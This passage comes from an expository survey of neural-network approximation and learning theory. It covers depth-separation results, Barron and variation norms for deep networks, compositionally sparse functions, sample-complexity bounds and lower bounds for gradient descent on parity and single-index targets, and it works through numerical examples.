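The target is artificial, since it can change sign when |x| changes by an amount of order d^(−3/2). *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) extended the result to a much simpler function, which equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. The shell function is a combination of about d² such functions. If small shallow networks could approximate each of them closely enough, their sum would approximate the shell function, which the earlier result rules out. Because the errors of all the networks add up, each network would need a squared error of order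 1/d⁴. With 100 inputs, that is 10^(−8), up to a constant. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that a small shallow network can approximate the ball function accurately enough for most uses.

### Composing Barron functions

The two-step construction for radial functions extends to longer compositions. In *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions*, Lee, Ge and colleagues (2017) considered targets of the form f_l(…f_2(f_1(x))), where every output of every step has a bounded Barron constant. They approximated each step by a shallow network and stacked these networks. The linear output of one network merges with the inner weights of the next, so the full network has l hidden layers.

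Suppose each replacement has a root-mean-square error of at most ε, and no step stretches distances. Each step then adds at most ε to the error from earlier steps without enlarging that error, so the total after l steps is at most lε. This works because Barron's theorem holds for every input distribution, and the last network's inputs come from approximate versions of the earlier steps, whose output distribution we don't control.

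Some of these approximate values may fall outside the region where the next step has a small constant, so Lee and colleagues bound each constant on a slightly larger region. The few inputs that leave this larger region raise the total error to order l^(3/2)ε. Step i needs about 4C_i²m_i/ε² units for each of its m_i outputs. If the constants stay the same, doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the units per output by about eight for a fixed total error.

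The error bound depends heavily on how much each step can stretch distances. If each of l steps can stretch them by a factor of K, Poggio (2025), *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, bounds the maximum error by lK^(l−1)ε. For ten steps with K = 2, the bound is 5,120ε.

Compositions of Barron functions form a larger class than Barron functions with moderate constants. Lee and colleagues give an example, a one-variable function of |x|² that is concentrated on a thin spherical shell. The Barron constants of |x|² and of the one-variable function grow polynomially with the number of inputs, but the constant of their composition grows exponentially.

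The proof has to show that no extension of the function beyond the region of interest has a small constant. It multiplies the function's gradient by a bump that vanishes outside the region. The product is the same for every extension, and its Fourier transform gives a lower bound on the constant. Eldan and Shamir's theorem shows that a closely related function is also hard for shallow networks to approximate.

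### Variation norms for deeper networks

The variation norm extends to deeper networks by applying its definition recursively. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks*, start with affine functions. At each further level, they apply the ReLU to functions of norm at most 1 from the level below and form weighted mixtures of the results. A function's norm is again the smallest total absolute weight needed to represent it this way. For a finite network, this norm is at most the path norm, which is now the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path.

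The norm of a composition g(f(x)) is at most the norm of g times the largest norm among the components of f. A function's norm in any deeper space is at most twice its original norm, so every shallow function with finite norm also has finite norm in the deeper spaces.

The approximation theorem is less encouraging. For a function with norm 1 and L hidden layers, E and Wojtowytsch sample m units for the last hidden layer. Each unit applies the ReLU to its own mixture, requiring a separate sample for each, so the layer below needs m² units, the one below that m³, and so on. The root-mean-square error is of order L/√m, but the number of parameters M grows like m^(2L−1).

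| Hidden layers | Error with M parameters | Factor in M to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M^(−1/2) | 4 |
| 2 | M^(−1/6) | 64 |
| 3 | M^(−1/10) | 1,024 |

E and Wojtowytsch call this a "curse of depth". It arises partly because the count includes every parameter, though most of them are zero. Counting only the weights in the tree of samples gives an exponent of 1/(2L). They did not know whether a better construction exists.

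Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, reach the same spaces for ReLU by taking convex hulls repeatedly, and they extend the construction to smooth activations such as GELU and tanh. They also greatly improve the bound on overfitting. E and Wojtowytsch's bound on the Rademacher complexity grows like 2^L, while Nakhleh and Nowak's bound for ReLU is proportional to

√((L log 2 + log(d+1))/N),

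where N is the number of examples and L counts the output as a layer. With 100 inputs, 10,000 examples and ten hidden layers, the first bound is about 33, which is useless for functions that never exceed 1. The second is about 0.07 if the constant for the domain is 1.

Describing a function of norm 1 in the depth-L class on d inputs to within ε takes at most a constant times (L + log d)/ε² bits. With 100 inputs, the shallow class already needs order ε^(−1.94) bits, so extra layers raise the exponent of 1/ε only slightly, from 1.94 to at most 2.

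Even so, the deeper space contains functions that the shallow one excludes. One example is the pyramid

max(a − |x_1| − … − |x_d|, 0).

Pyramids like this have an infinite shallow norm when d is at least 2. A network with two hidden layers can represent them using 2d units in the first layer to compute the absolute values and one unit in the second to subtract them from a and set negative results to zero. Its path norm is 2d + a, which is 201 for a pyramid of height 1 with 100 inputs.

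### High frequencies stay expensive

With one input, depth adds almost nothing to these spaces. Nakhleh and Nowak proved that a function's shallow norm is at most twice its norm at any depth. They track the sum of the slope's total variation and terms for the height and slope at the two ends of the interval. Applying a ReLU creates a kink where the function crosses zero, but it also removes everything below zero. Below zero, the function either turned back, which required slope changes at least as large as the new kink, or continued to the end of the interval, where the end terms include its slope. The sum therefore never increases, and because it is at most 2 for the linear functions at the start, it is at most 2 at every depth.

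This also limits functions of many inputs, because restricting a deep network to a line gives a deep network with one input. If a function on the unit ball has norm 1 at any depth, its slope along a line through the centre has total variation at most 2.

The best-known example of the power of depth is Telgarsky's sawtooth, which composes a triangular function with itself. Ten compositions take 30 ReLU units and produce 1,023 kinks, while a shallow network needs at least 1,023 units to produce as many. But the slopes double with every composition, and this sawtooth's norm is more than a million at every depth. If the triangle is scaled to a sixth of its original height, its norm is at most 1, but composing it with itself then shrinks it without adding teeth.

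Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that many known benefits of depth come from amplifying the signal at each layer and disappear once the norm includes that amplification. This holds for the sawtooth but not for Eldan and Shamir's function. The ReLU network with two hidden layers that approximates their function has polynomially many paths, with weights at most polynomial in d, so its path norm is also polynomial. A network with one hidden layer needs weight exponential in d. Nakhleh and Nowak also cite Parkinson and colleagues, who show the same gap for the sum of squared weights. High frequencies raise the norm at every depth, but a shallow network also has to cover exponentially many directions.

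Little is known about depths beyond two hidden layers. Nakhleh and Nowak know of no function whose norm is finite for three hidden layers but infinite for two. Separating depths by network size is also hard, because Vardi and Shamir showed that doing so for three hidden layers and any larger constant depth would, under mild conditions, imply lower bounds for threshold circuits that complexity theorists have long been unable to prove.

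### The error from each layer

E and Wojtowytsch's sampling gives every unit its own subnetwork, while ordinary networks share the units of one layer among all the units of the next. Welper (2026), in *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, analyses shared layers. Take an infinitely wide network that fits the target exactly, and sample m_l units for layer l. With the best choice of network and sampling distributions, the expected loss is

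B_1²/m_1 + … + B_L²/m_L,

plus terms of order 1/m², where m is the smallest width. B_l² measures how much the units in layer l vary, weighted by how sensitive the loss is to that layer's output. With one hidden layer and squared error, it is the variance in Maurey's lemma.

Depth adds terms to this sum but does not change the 1/m rate. Sensitivity can still grow with depth if later layers amplify errors. The formula also suggests making each layer's width proportional to its B_l, which minimizes the sum for fixed B_l and a fixed total number of units. If B_1 = 3 and B_2 = 1, splitting 400 units as 300 and 100 gives a loss of 0.04, compared with 0.05 for an equal split.

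Welper aims to keep the 1/m rate for a wider class of targets, not to find a faster rate. The formula alone does not identify that class, because the B_l depend on the choice of infinitely wide network. Finding the best network for a given target is a separate optimisation problem.

### Classes with a Barron boundary

A classifier that outputs 1 for one class and 0 for the other jumps at the boundary between them, so its spectral Barron norm is infinite. Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, require only the boundary to be regular. Near each of its points, the boundary must be the graph of one coordinate as a function of the other d − 1, and this function must have a finite Fourier norm of Barron's type.

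Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when x_1 is at most h(x_2, …, x_d). A shallow network approximates h with a maximum error of order N^(−1/2). The next layer applies a steep step to the difference between this approximation and x_1, so the result is wrong only in a thin tube around the boundary. A third hidden layer helps join the local pieces into one classifier.

For uniformly distributed inputs, a network with three hidden layers and order d + N units can reduce the fraction of misclassified inputs to order d^(3/2)N^(−1/2). The exponent of N is nearly the best possible. When d = 100, no rate faster than N^(−0.510) can hold for the whole class if the depth stays bounded and the weights grow at most polynomially.

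The dimension appears only as a polynomial factor, but with 100 inputs that factor is 1,000. If the other constants were 1, guaranteeing a share of errors of at most 0.1 would take 100 million units. Each local piece also needs its own part of the network, and a complicated boundary in high dimension may need a very large number of pieces.

The result also depends on the input distribution. Under some distributions, a thin tube around the boundary contains a large share of the inputs, and Caragea and colleagues show that no rate holds for arbitrary distributions. For uniform inputs and m training examples, the network with the fewest training errors misclassifies a fraction of inputs of order at most d^(3/4) log(dm) m^(−1/4). Halving this bound requires more than 16 times as many examples.

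### Building a function from small pieces

Barron norms restrict how rough each step of a composition can be. One can instead restrict how many variables each step takes. A function is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of polynomially many functions, each of which takes at most a small, constant number of inputs. For example, a binary tree over eight inputs computes

h_7(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2), h_2(x_3,x_4)), h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6), h_4(x_7,x_8))).

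The output depends on all eight inputs, but each of the seven functions takes only two. If they are Lipschitz, approximating one of them to within ε takes order ε^(−2) parameters, as on a two-dimensional grid. A deep network can use one small subnetwork per function and connect them in the same tree. For d inputs there are d − 1 functions, so the total is of order dε^(−2). Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, restate a 2017 theorem of Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues that compares this with order ε^(−d) for shallow networks. Leaving out constants, the numbers of parameters are:

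| Inputs | Error | One hidden layer | Deep network matching the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 10^8 | 800 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 10^16 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10^100 | 10,000 |

More generally, if the target is a composition of s functions, each with k inputs and smoothness r, the deep network needs order sε^(−k/r) parameters. The exponent depends on k instead of d.

The constants hide how much errors can grow as they pass through the composition. A balanced tree with 1,024 inputs has ten levels, so if each function can double an error, the factor is the 5,120 from before. Making every piece 5,120 times as accurate multiplies the number of parameters by about 26 million, which is still polynomial in d. A chain that takes in one new input at a time has 1,023 levels, and its factor is above 10^300. Compositional sparsity therefore keeps the number of parameters manageable only if errors do not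 grow too much through the levels.

The figure for shallow networks is a worst case over a class of functions, and many functions with a tree structure are much easier. One is the product of eight inputs, which Poggio uses as an example of a function that a shallow network can represent only with exponentially many units. If each input is 1 or −1, the product is the parity function, which a shallow network computes with about d units for d inputs. If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the mean square of the product is 3^(−8), or about 0.00015, so always outputting zero is accurate enough for most purposes.

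### Is every computable function compositionally sparse?

Danhofer and colleagues argue that compositional sparsity is almost universal, because every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has it. They prove this by unrolling the computation into a circuit. At each time step, the new content of a memory cell depends on a constant number of cells from the step before, so gates with a few inputs can compute it. Since the computation takes polynomially many steps, the circuit has polynomially many gates.

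Addition is a simple example. The sum of two 50-bit numbers depends on 100 inputs, but a logic circuit can compute each digit of the sum from two input digits and a carry. A small ReLU network can reproduce each gate exactly on zeros and ones, and connecting these networks as in the circuit gives a deep network whose size is polynomial in the number of bits.

The claim does rule out some functions. By a counting argument, almost all yes-or-no functions of 100 inputs need more than 10^26 gates. But the claim is nearly circular as an explanation of why networks work, because a computer can evaluate a network of polynomial size in polynomial time if its weights have polynomially many digits. "Efficiently computable" and "has a small deep network" therefore mean nearly the same thing.

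The translation is also less direct for real numbers. Poggio's version fixes a precision and gives the network the binary digits of the inputs. A network that receives real numbers would first have to extract the digits, which can jump when the input changes slightly. The circuit's gates are therefore not the Lipschitz functions that the dε^(−2) count assumes, so that count does not automatically apply to every computable function.

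A more serious limitation is that every circuit of polynomial size has the property, including circuits designed to be impossible to learn. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result of Goldreich and colleagues on this point. If one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute but hard to invert), no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits of polynomial size from examples, however it represents its answer.

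The obstacle is computation, since the examples can contain enough information. A circuit with 10,000 gates of three inputs each takes about half a million bits to describe, so roughly that many examples would be enough for a learner that could try every circuit. Efficient computability thus explains why small networks exist for so many tasks, but not why a learner can find them.

Danhofer and colleagues accept this and point to narrower classes that are learnable. One consists of polynomials with only s terms in n yes-or-no variables, which a convex optimisation method can learn from on the order of s²n examples. Another consists of staircase functions, such as x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, in which each term extends the previous one by a variable. These functions are easier to learn because their parts provide useful information about the whole, which compositional sparsity alone does not guarantee.

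### Compositions under a norm bound

The parameter counts for compositional functions don't suit networks that have more parameters than training examples. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, limit the size of the weights instead. For each layer, they take the square root of the sum of its squared weights, with an adjustment for biases. They then multiply these values across layers and require the product to be at most K. The network can have any width within this limit.

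The path norm is never larger than the product of the layers' norms, so if the first-layer weights are suitably normalised, every network that Huang and colleagues allow also has a deep variation norm of at most K. Their theorem therefore shows that functions of moderate deep variation norm can approximate compositionally sparse targets.

For a binary tree of Lipschitz functions with L levels, their bound on the maximum error is of order K^(−1/(6L)). With eight inputs, L is 3, and halving the error multiplies K by 2^18, or 262,144. K bounds the product of the norms of the network's 13 layers of weights, so each layer's norm has to grow only by a factor of about 2.6. For arbitrary Lipschitz functions of eight inputs, their bound is of order K^(−1/37), and halving the error multiplies K by about 10^11.

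The exponent contains the number of levels instead of the number of inputs, but a balanced tree over d inputs has log₂ d levels, so halving the error multiplies K by d^6. For a fixed accuracy, the required K is polynomial in d, although the power grows as the error shrinks, as in Chen, Lu and Lu's bound for differential equations.

The guarantee on the number of training examples is still weak. Combining this rate with Nakhleh and Nowak's complexity bound gives about (1/ε)^(12 log₂ d + 2) examples for error ε, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. A method that ignores the tree and treats the target as an arbitrary Lipschitz function needs about (1/ε)^(d+2). With eight inputs, the exponents are 38 and 10, so the method that ignores the tree has the better guarantee. Using the tree starts to improve the guarantee at about 75 inputs, and with 1,024 inputs the exponents are 122 and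 1,026.

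## From a small network that exists to one that training finds

To prove an approximation theorem, we assume that we know the target and show that a small network comes close to it. A learner has only examples of the target, so it needs enough of them to tell a good network from a bad one, and then it has to find the good one among an enormous number of candidates.

### Counting the candidates

In 1994, Barron bounded the number of training examples needed by restricting the choice of network to a finite list. He limited the total outer weight to C, a bound on the target's Fourier norm, and rounded every parameter to a grid fine enough that the rounding hardly changes the output. A network with n units and d inputs has about nd parameters. Let N be the number of training examples and K the number of networks on the list. If the number of values each parameter can take is at most a fixed power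 of N, then log K is at most of order nd log N.

The learner picks the network on the list with the smallest squared error on the examples. Suppose a network's true squared error is larger than that of the best one by Δ. The probability that it nevertheless looks better on N examples is roughly e^(−cNΔ) for some constant c. Adding this up over the whole list gives K e^(−cNΔ), which is small once Δ is larger than (log K)/(cN). The learner therefore loses an amount of order (nd/N) log N by not knowing which network is best. Adding the approximation error gives the total from the first section, which is of order

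C²/n + (nd/N) log N.

The two terms are equal at n = C(N/(d log N))^(1/2), and the total is then of order

C((d/N) log N)^(1/2).

If all the hidden constants were 1, a target with C = 1 and 100 inputs would need about 72 million examples and 200 units to reach a squared error of 0.01. With C = 10, it would need about 9 billion examples and 20,000 units. The learner doesn't need to know C in advance, because Barron also proved the same order of error for a method that penalizes complexity and chooses the number of units from the data.

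Halving this bound takes slightly more than four times as many examples in any dimension, compared with 2^51 times as many for Lipschitz targets with 100 inputs. With that many inputs, targets in a classical smoothness class would need 50 derivatives to reach the exponent 1/2.

The estimator in this theorem searches the whole list of networks. A network with 200 units and 100 inputs has 20,401 parameters, so even with only ten grid values per parameter, the list would contain 10^20,401 candidates.

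### Counting weight instead of units

The term (nd/N) log N is useless when a network has more parameters than training examples, as many modern networks do. A bound on the variation norm still works because it limits the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels.

To see why, give each input x_i a random sign ξ_i and look for the function f of variation norm at most V that makes

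|ξ_1 f(x_1) + … + ξ_N f(x_N)| / N

as large as possible. This expression depends linearly on f before we take the absolute value, and f is a mixture of units with total weight at most V. No mixture can do better than putting all its weight on the best single unit. A standard inequality, the contraction principle, lets us remove the ReLU from that unit at the cost of a factor of 2. If we normalise the unit's weights and bias together to a vector v of length 1, what remains is the inner product of v with the sum of the vectors ξ_i(x_i,1). Its largest possible value is the length of that sum.

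The signs are independent, so the cross terms vanish on average, as in Maurey's lemma. On the unit ball each vector (x_i,1) has a squared length of at most 2, and the sum therefore has a mean squared length of at most 2N. The Rademacher complexity is at most

2√2 V/√N.

With V = 1 and 10,000 examples this is 0.028, whatever the number of inputs or hidden units. The network may be infinitely wide.

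Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, use nearly the same calculation, with the inputs and units exchanged, to show that a random sample of n units approximates a function of bounded variation norm with a maximum error over the ball of order n^(−1/2) and a constant that does not depend on d. They also study least-squares training of networks with fixed depth, any width, and bounded weights. For targets in the variation ball, the squared error is of order N^(−1/2), up to logarithms.

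### The best possible rate, and its price

Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, studied shallow ReLU networks trained with weight decay on N noisy examples of a target function of d variables with a bounded Radon-domain norm. If training reaches a global minimum, the network's squared error is of order N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithmic factors. No method has a better exponent for this class of targets.

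One can guess this exponent from the metric entropy. Describing a function in the variation ball to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−2d/(d+3)) bits, while N noisy examples provide on the order of Nε² bits to distinguish functions about ε apart. Equating the two gives ε² = N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

Linear methods, whose prediction is a linear function of the observed labels, do much worse. They include kernel methods with a fixed kernel. Parhi and Nowak proved that every such method has squared error at least of order N^(−3/(d+3)) for some targets in the class.

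| Targets | Method | Squared error, without logarithms | Examples needed to halve it, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | best possible | N^(−2/(d+2)) | × 2 × 10^15 |
| Variation ball | linear methods, at best | N^(−3/(d+3)) | × 2 × 10^10 |
| Variation ball | any width, bounded weights | N^(−1/2) | × 4 |
| Variation ball | best possible | N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) | × 3.9 |

Yang and Zhou reach the rates in the first and last rows with the same kind of shallow network, fitted by least squares, changing only the number of units. This is another form of the adaptivity that Bach found. For a million examples and 100 inputs, their formulas give about 900 units for the variation ball and about 760,000 for Lipschitz targets, ignoring constants. But Yang and Zhou's bounds contain a factor of (log N)^4, which is about 36,000 for a million examples. If every other constant were 1, the bound for the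 variation ball would not fall below 1 until N reached about 10^11. The constants in Parhi and Nowak's theorem also depend on d in an unspecified way.

Parhi and Nowak illustrated the advantage over linear methods with two functions of two variables. A thin-plate spline, which is a linear method, and a ReLU network both recovered a sum of three Gaussian bumps well from noisy samples. The network also recovered a triangular wave that varies in only one direction, but the spline recovered it poorly. They tuned both methods by hand and compared the plots by eye, so the experiment shows how the network adapts to a direction but doesn't test the rates. With only two inputs, it also can't test the effect of high dimension.

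In their later overview, Parhi and Nowak use David Donoho's term "mixed variation" for the target functions. A function in the variation ball can vary weakly in many directions or strongly in a few, but not strongly in many. This restriction keeps the class small enough to learn from a moderate number of examples.

### When good approximation does not help the learner

*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) defines its class of targets by how well small networks approximate them. A function on the unit cube belongs to the class if, for every n, some ReLU network with at most n non-zero weights approximates it with a maximum error of at most n^(−α). The definition also limits the networks' depth and the size of their weights. A large α means that the approximation error falls very quickly as the networks grow. This does not by itself guarantee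 that a learner's error falls as quickly with the number of samples, although n samples may seem enough to fix n weights.

Polynomials on classical smoothness classes fulfil this hope, since their error falls at the same rate in samples as in coefficients, but networks do not. The proof uses the same pyramids as the argument about Lipschitz functions. If we cut the cube into 2m cells, m samples leave at least m of them empty, and the learner will miss a pyramid in an empty cell. A network with two hidden layers can build the pyramid from a fixed number of units, wherever the cell is. A shallow network cannot do so when there are at least two inputs, so the theorem assumes that the class allows at least two hidden layers.

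How tall can the pyramid be? A network with n bounded weights can reach a slope of about n^γ, where γ depends on the depth and on how large the weights may be. A pyramid of width 1/w and height h has a slope of about hw. Smaller networks may have to output zero, so h must not exceed n^(−α) at the size n where the pyramid first becomes possible. Setting h = n^(−α) and hw = n^γ gives

h = w^(−α/(α+γ)).

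With 2m cells, w is of order m^(1/d), so the maximum error cannot fall faster than m^(−(1/d)·α/(α+γ)). Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that this exponent is exact. Its size stays below 1/d however large α is, so with 100 inputs, halving the guaranteed maximum error takes more than 2^100 times as many samples. If the depth may grow without limit, γ is infinite and the guaranteed maximum error cannot fall as any power of m.

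A single missed pyramid matters less under the mean squared error, because it covers only about 1/m of the cube. In the most favourable case, its height is of order m^(−1/d), so its root-mean-square size is of order m^(−1/2−1/d). Grohs and Voigtlaender's original upper bound on the exponent could be as large as 3/2. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) lowered it to 1/2 + 1/d, and to 1/p + 1/d when the error is an average of p-th powers. With α = 10 and 100 inputs, halving the error takes only 7 per cent more weights but at least 3.9 times as many samples.

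Grohs and colleagues showed that the gap also occurs in operator learning, where the input is itself a function, such as the initial state of a physical system. The exponent there is at most 1/p, and no positive exponent is possible for the maximum error over a compact set of inputs.

These theorems bound the number of samples needed and place no limit on computation, so they hold for any training algorithm and need no unproven assumption. Their consequences for mean squared error are also milder than the phrase "theory-to-practice gap" suggests. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that some method achieves an exponent of at least 1/(2 + 2/α) for root-mean-square error, or 0.45 for α = 10, provided that the depth grows at most like a power of log n. That exponent does not depend on the dimension, but the learner loses the very fast rate that a large α would suggest.

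A bound on the norm guarantees a slower approximation rate, so less accuracy can be lost when the network has to be found from samples. For Barron's Fourier class, the error with n units falls like n^(−1/2), apart from small improvements. In 2022 Voigtlaender proved that the best root-mean-square error from m noise-free samples in dimension d is of order m^(−1/2−1/d), up to logarithms. When d is large, the error therefore falls at nearly the same rate in the number of samples as in the number of units.

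Even so, a bounded norm does not rule out a large maximum error. For example, with 100 inputs, a Gaussian spike of width 0.16 and height 0.016 has a C_f of at most 1. Balls of radius 0.8 around the samples each cover at most 0.8^100 of the unit ball's volume, so with fewer than 4.9 billion samples, some point in the unit ball is at least 0.8 away from all of them. A spike centred there is below 0.0000001 at every sample, so very slight noise would hide it. Missing the spike hardly affects the mean squared error under a uniform distribution, but it means that accuracy is not guaranteed at every input.

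### How long gradient descent takes

The remaining problem is to find the network. Gradient descent changes all the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, and gradient flow is its limit for very small steps. In 2020, Wojtowytsch and E proved that for some Lipschitz target, the squared error of a shallow network under gradient flow cannot fall faster than t^(−4/(d−2)) in the training time t. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, extended this to smoother targets. For every r below d/2, some target with r continuous derivatives has an error that cannot fall faster than

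t^(−4r/(d−2r)).

Both results hold for any width, including infinite width, and any number of training examples. Their time scale is that of the mean-field regime, where the output is an average over the units.

The proof first bounds how far the weights can move. Under gradient flow, the training error falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. The error can fall by at most its initial value R, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the weights move a distance of at most √(Rt) by time t. Their mean square therefore grows at most linearly in t. Each unit contributes the product of an inner and an outer weight to the Barron norm. This product is at most half the sum of the two weights' squares, so the norm also grows at most linearly.

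Na and Yang then show that some smooth targets need a very large norm. They choose n small balls in the cube and estimate integrals by averaging over them. By the Rademacher bound, the balls can be chosen so that the error is at most of order κn^(−1/2) for every function of Barron norm κ. But some function with r bounded derivatives vanishes on all the balls and still has an integral of order n^(−r/d). If κ is much smaller than n^(1/2−r/d), no function of norm κ can approximate this function closely. Choosing n to match κ gives a root-mean-square error at least of order κ^(−2r/(d−2r)), and substituting a multiple of t for κ and squaring gives the theorem. Finally, they combine the bad functions for infinitely many values of n into a single target.

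With 100 inputs, the bound depends strongly on r:

| Derivatives r | Exponent of 1/t | Factor in training time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 24 million |
| 2 | 0.083 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 25 | 2 | 1.4 |

For each fixed r, the curse does appear as d grows, but with 100 inputs and ten derivatives the theorem alone still allows quite fast training. Because it is a lower bound on the error, actual training may be much slower. The theorem shows only that the error exceeds any power of 1/t faster than the theorem's rate at arbitrarily late times, and it does not cover methods with momentum.

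All of these bad targets have an infinite Barron norm. If the norm were finite, networks of bounded norm could approximate the target as closely as we like, and the argument would fail. The theorem therefore leaves open whether gradient flow is fast on the targets for which Barron-type theorems guarantee small networks. For those targets, Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that the gradient flow of an infinitely wide network reaches a global minimum if it converges and the units start sufficiently spread out, under some technical conditions. But they gave no bound on the time this takes or on the width a finite network needs.

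### Parity: a small norm and a hard search

A simple function, the parity of k bits, shows that a small norm doesn't guarantee an easy search. Suppose the input is d random bits, k of which are chosen in secret. The target is 1 if an even number of the chosen bits are 1, and −1 otherwise.

If s is the sum of the chosen bits, the target is cos(πs), a single wave with a Fourier norm of πk on the unit cube. A ReLU network can also compute it exactly with k units, since the function only has to zigzag between 1 and −1:

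1 − 2 ReLU(s) + 4 ReLU(s − 1) − 4 ReLU(s − 2) + …

For k = 20 this takes 20 units, and the Fourier norm is about 63. About 80 random examples would also be enough to identify the right 20 bits out of 100, because there are about 5.4 × 10^20 possible choices and each example rules out half of the remaining wrong ones on average.

Gradient descent has great difficulty finding it. The derivative of the mean squared error with respect to a weight θ is

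2E[f ∂f/∂θ] − 2E[target × ∂f/∂θ],

where f is the network's output and E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the secret bits, and it is the correlation between the target and the function ∂f/∂θ. Parities of different sets of bits are perpendicular. As in Barron's argument against fixed features, the squared correlations of one function with all K parities add up to at most its mean square. For a typical choice of the secret bits, the correlation is therefore at most about 1/√K of the function's size, which is 4 × 10^(−11) here. The average over a batch of B examples has a random error of order 1/√B, so it would take on the order of 10^20 examples to see which way the gradient points.

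A greedy learner has the same problem at each of Jones's steps. With each unit's inner weights scaled to length 1, the network above has a total outer weight of about 349, so at least one of its units has a correlation of 1/349 or more with the target. That unit points along the 20 secret bits, and the gradient provides almost no information about how to find it.

Michael Kearns's statistical query model generalizes this obstacle. The learner sees no individual examples. It can only request the average of a bounded function of the input and label, and the answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradients computed with a little noise are answers of this kind. If τ = 0.001, at most a million parities can noticeably change the answer to any one query, so a learner needs on the order of 5 × 10^14 queries to find which 20 of 100 bits determine the parity. This bound is proved for the model without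 any unproven assumption.

For small k, the search is manageable. There are only 4,950 pairs among 100 bits, and a typical correlation of 1/70 is easy to measure. In 2022, Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained by stochastic gradient descent learn sparse parities in a number of steps that grows roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k.

Other algorithms can find even the 20-bit parity quickly. Each noise-free example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in 100 unknowns that record which bits belong to the secret set. With about 110 examples, the equations almost always have a single solution, and Gaussian elimination finds it in roughly a million operations. It succeeds because it uses individual examples exactly, which the statistical query model doesn't allow. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent on a specially constructed network can imitate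 any efficient learning algorithm, including this one. The barrier therefore applies to noisy gradients, and to ordinary networks without such an algorithm built in.

Gaussian elimination fails when labels are noisy, because it needs every equation it uses to be correct. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a set of 100 equations is entirely correct with a probability of about 3 × 10^(−13). A well-known conjecture in cryptography is that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn general parities with noise.

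### Finding a few hidden directions

Parity on bits is an extreme case. In an easier setting, the inputs are normally distributed and the target g(w·x) depends on one hidden direction w of length 1. Bach's bounds show that a moderate number of examples can be enough, and more recent work is about how many an efficient algorithm needs to find w.

In d dimensions, a randomly initialised unit has an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden direction w, which is 0.1 when d = 100. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath showed in 2021 that how training proceeds from there depends on the information exponent p. This is the lowest degree of a polynomial in w·x that is correlated with the target after we subtract the target's mean. It is 1 for a ReLU without bias, 2 for the absolute value and 3 for z³ − 3z. The gradient's pull towards w is proportional to the overlap raised to the power p − 1, so in 100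 dimensions the pull is strong from the start when p = 1 but begins at about 0.0001 of that strength when p = 5.

Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once therefore needs about d examples when p = 1, slightly more when p = 2, and about d^(p−1) when p is at least 3. For p = 5 and 100 inputs, that is about 100 million examples. For any fixed p, this number grows polynomially in d, but the exponent can be arbitrarily large even though the target depends on a single direction.

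The number of examples needed depends partly on the algorithm. For z³ − 3z, the label is uncorrelated with z, but its cube is correlated with z (the mean of (z³ − 3z)³z is 324), so a method that cubes the labels first can find w with far fewer examples. In 2024 Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues defined the generative exponent k* as the smallest information exponent achievable by transforming the labels. They proved that when k* is at least 2, algorithms based on statistical queries or on low-degree polynomials need on the order of d^(k*/2) examples, and that an efficient method achieves this.

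The generative exponent of every polynomial g is at most 2, and gradient descent can exploit this without anyone transforming the labels by hand. When it uses the same examples twice, the first step puts the labels into the weights, so the second gradient contains products of labels. Lee, Oko and colleagues proved in 2024 that a shallow network trained this way learns polynomials of one hidden direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

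When a function depends on several hidden directions, the order in which a learner can find them matters. In 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz defined a function's leap as the largest number of new variables that the learner must find at once. The staircase function from the previous section, x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, has leap 1, whereas x_1x_2x_3 alone has leap 3. Abbe and his coauthors conjectured that with d inputs, the training time of stochastic gradient descent grows like d to the power of the leap, or d² if the leap is smaller than 2. They proved a version of this for some functions of normally distributed inputs. With 100 inputs, and leaving out constants, the conjecture gives 10,000 for the staircase, a million for the single product and 10^40 for a parity of 20 bits, which has leap 20.

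*The Generative Leap* (2025), by Damian, Lee and Bruna, combines the two ideas. It allows transformed labels and several hidden directions, and defines an exponent k* for finding the directions in stages. Finding them takes on the order of d^(k*/2) examples, or d if k* is below 2. An efficient method can do this with that many examples without knowing the form of the target, and the matching lower bound again applies to algorithms based on low-degree polynomials.

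These lower bounds are theorems about restricted kinds of algorithms. Researchers extend them to every efficient algorithm by assuming the low-degree conjecture, that low-degree polynomials do as well as any efficient method on a wide range of noisy problems. Buhai and colleagues disproved one precise version of this conjecture in 2025, so the bounds are good evidence of hardness but do not rule out an efficient algorithm of another kind.

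### What the worst-case results assume

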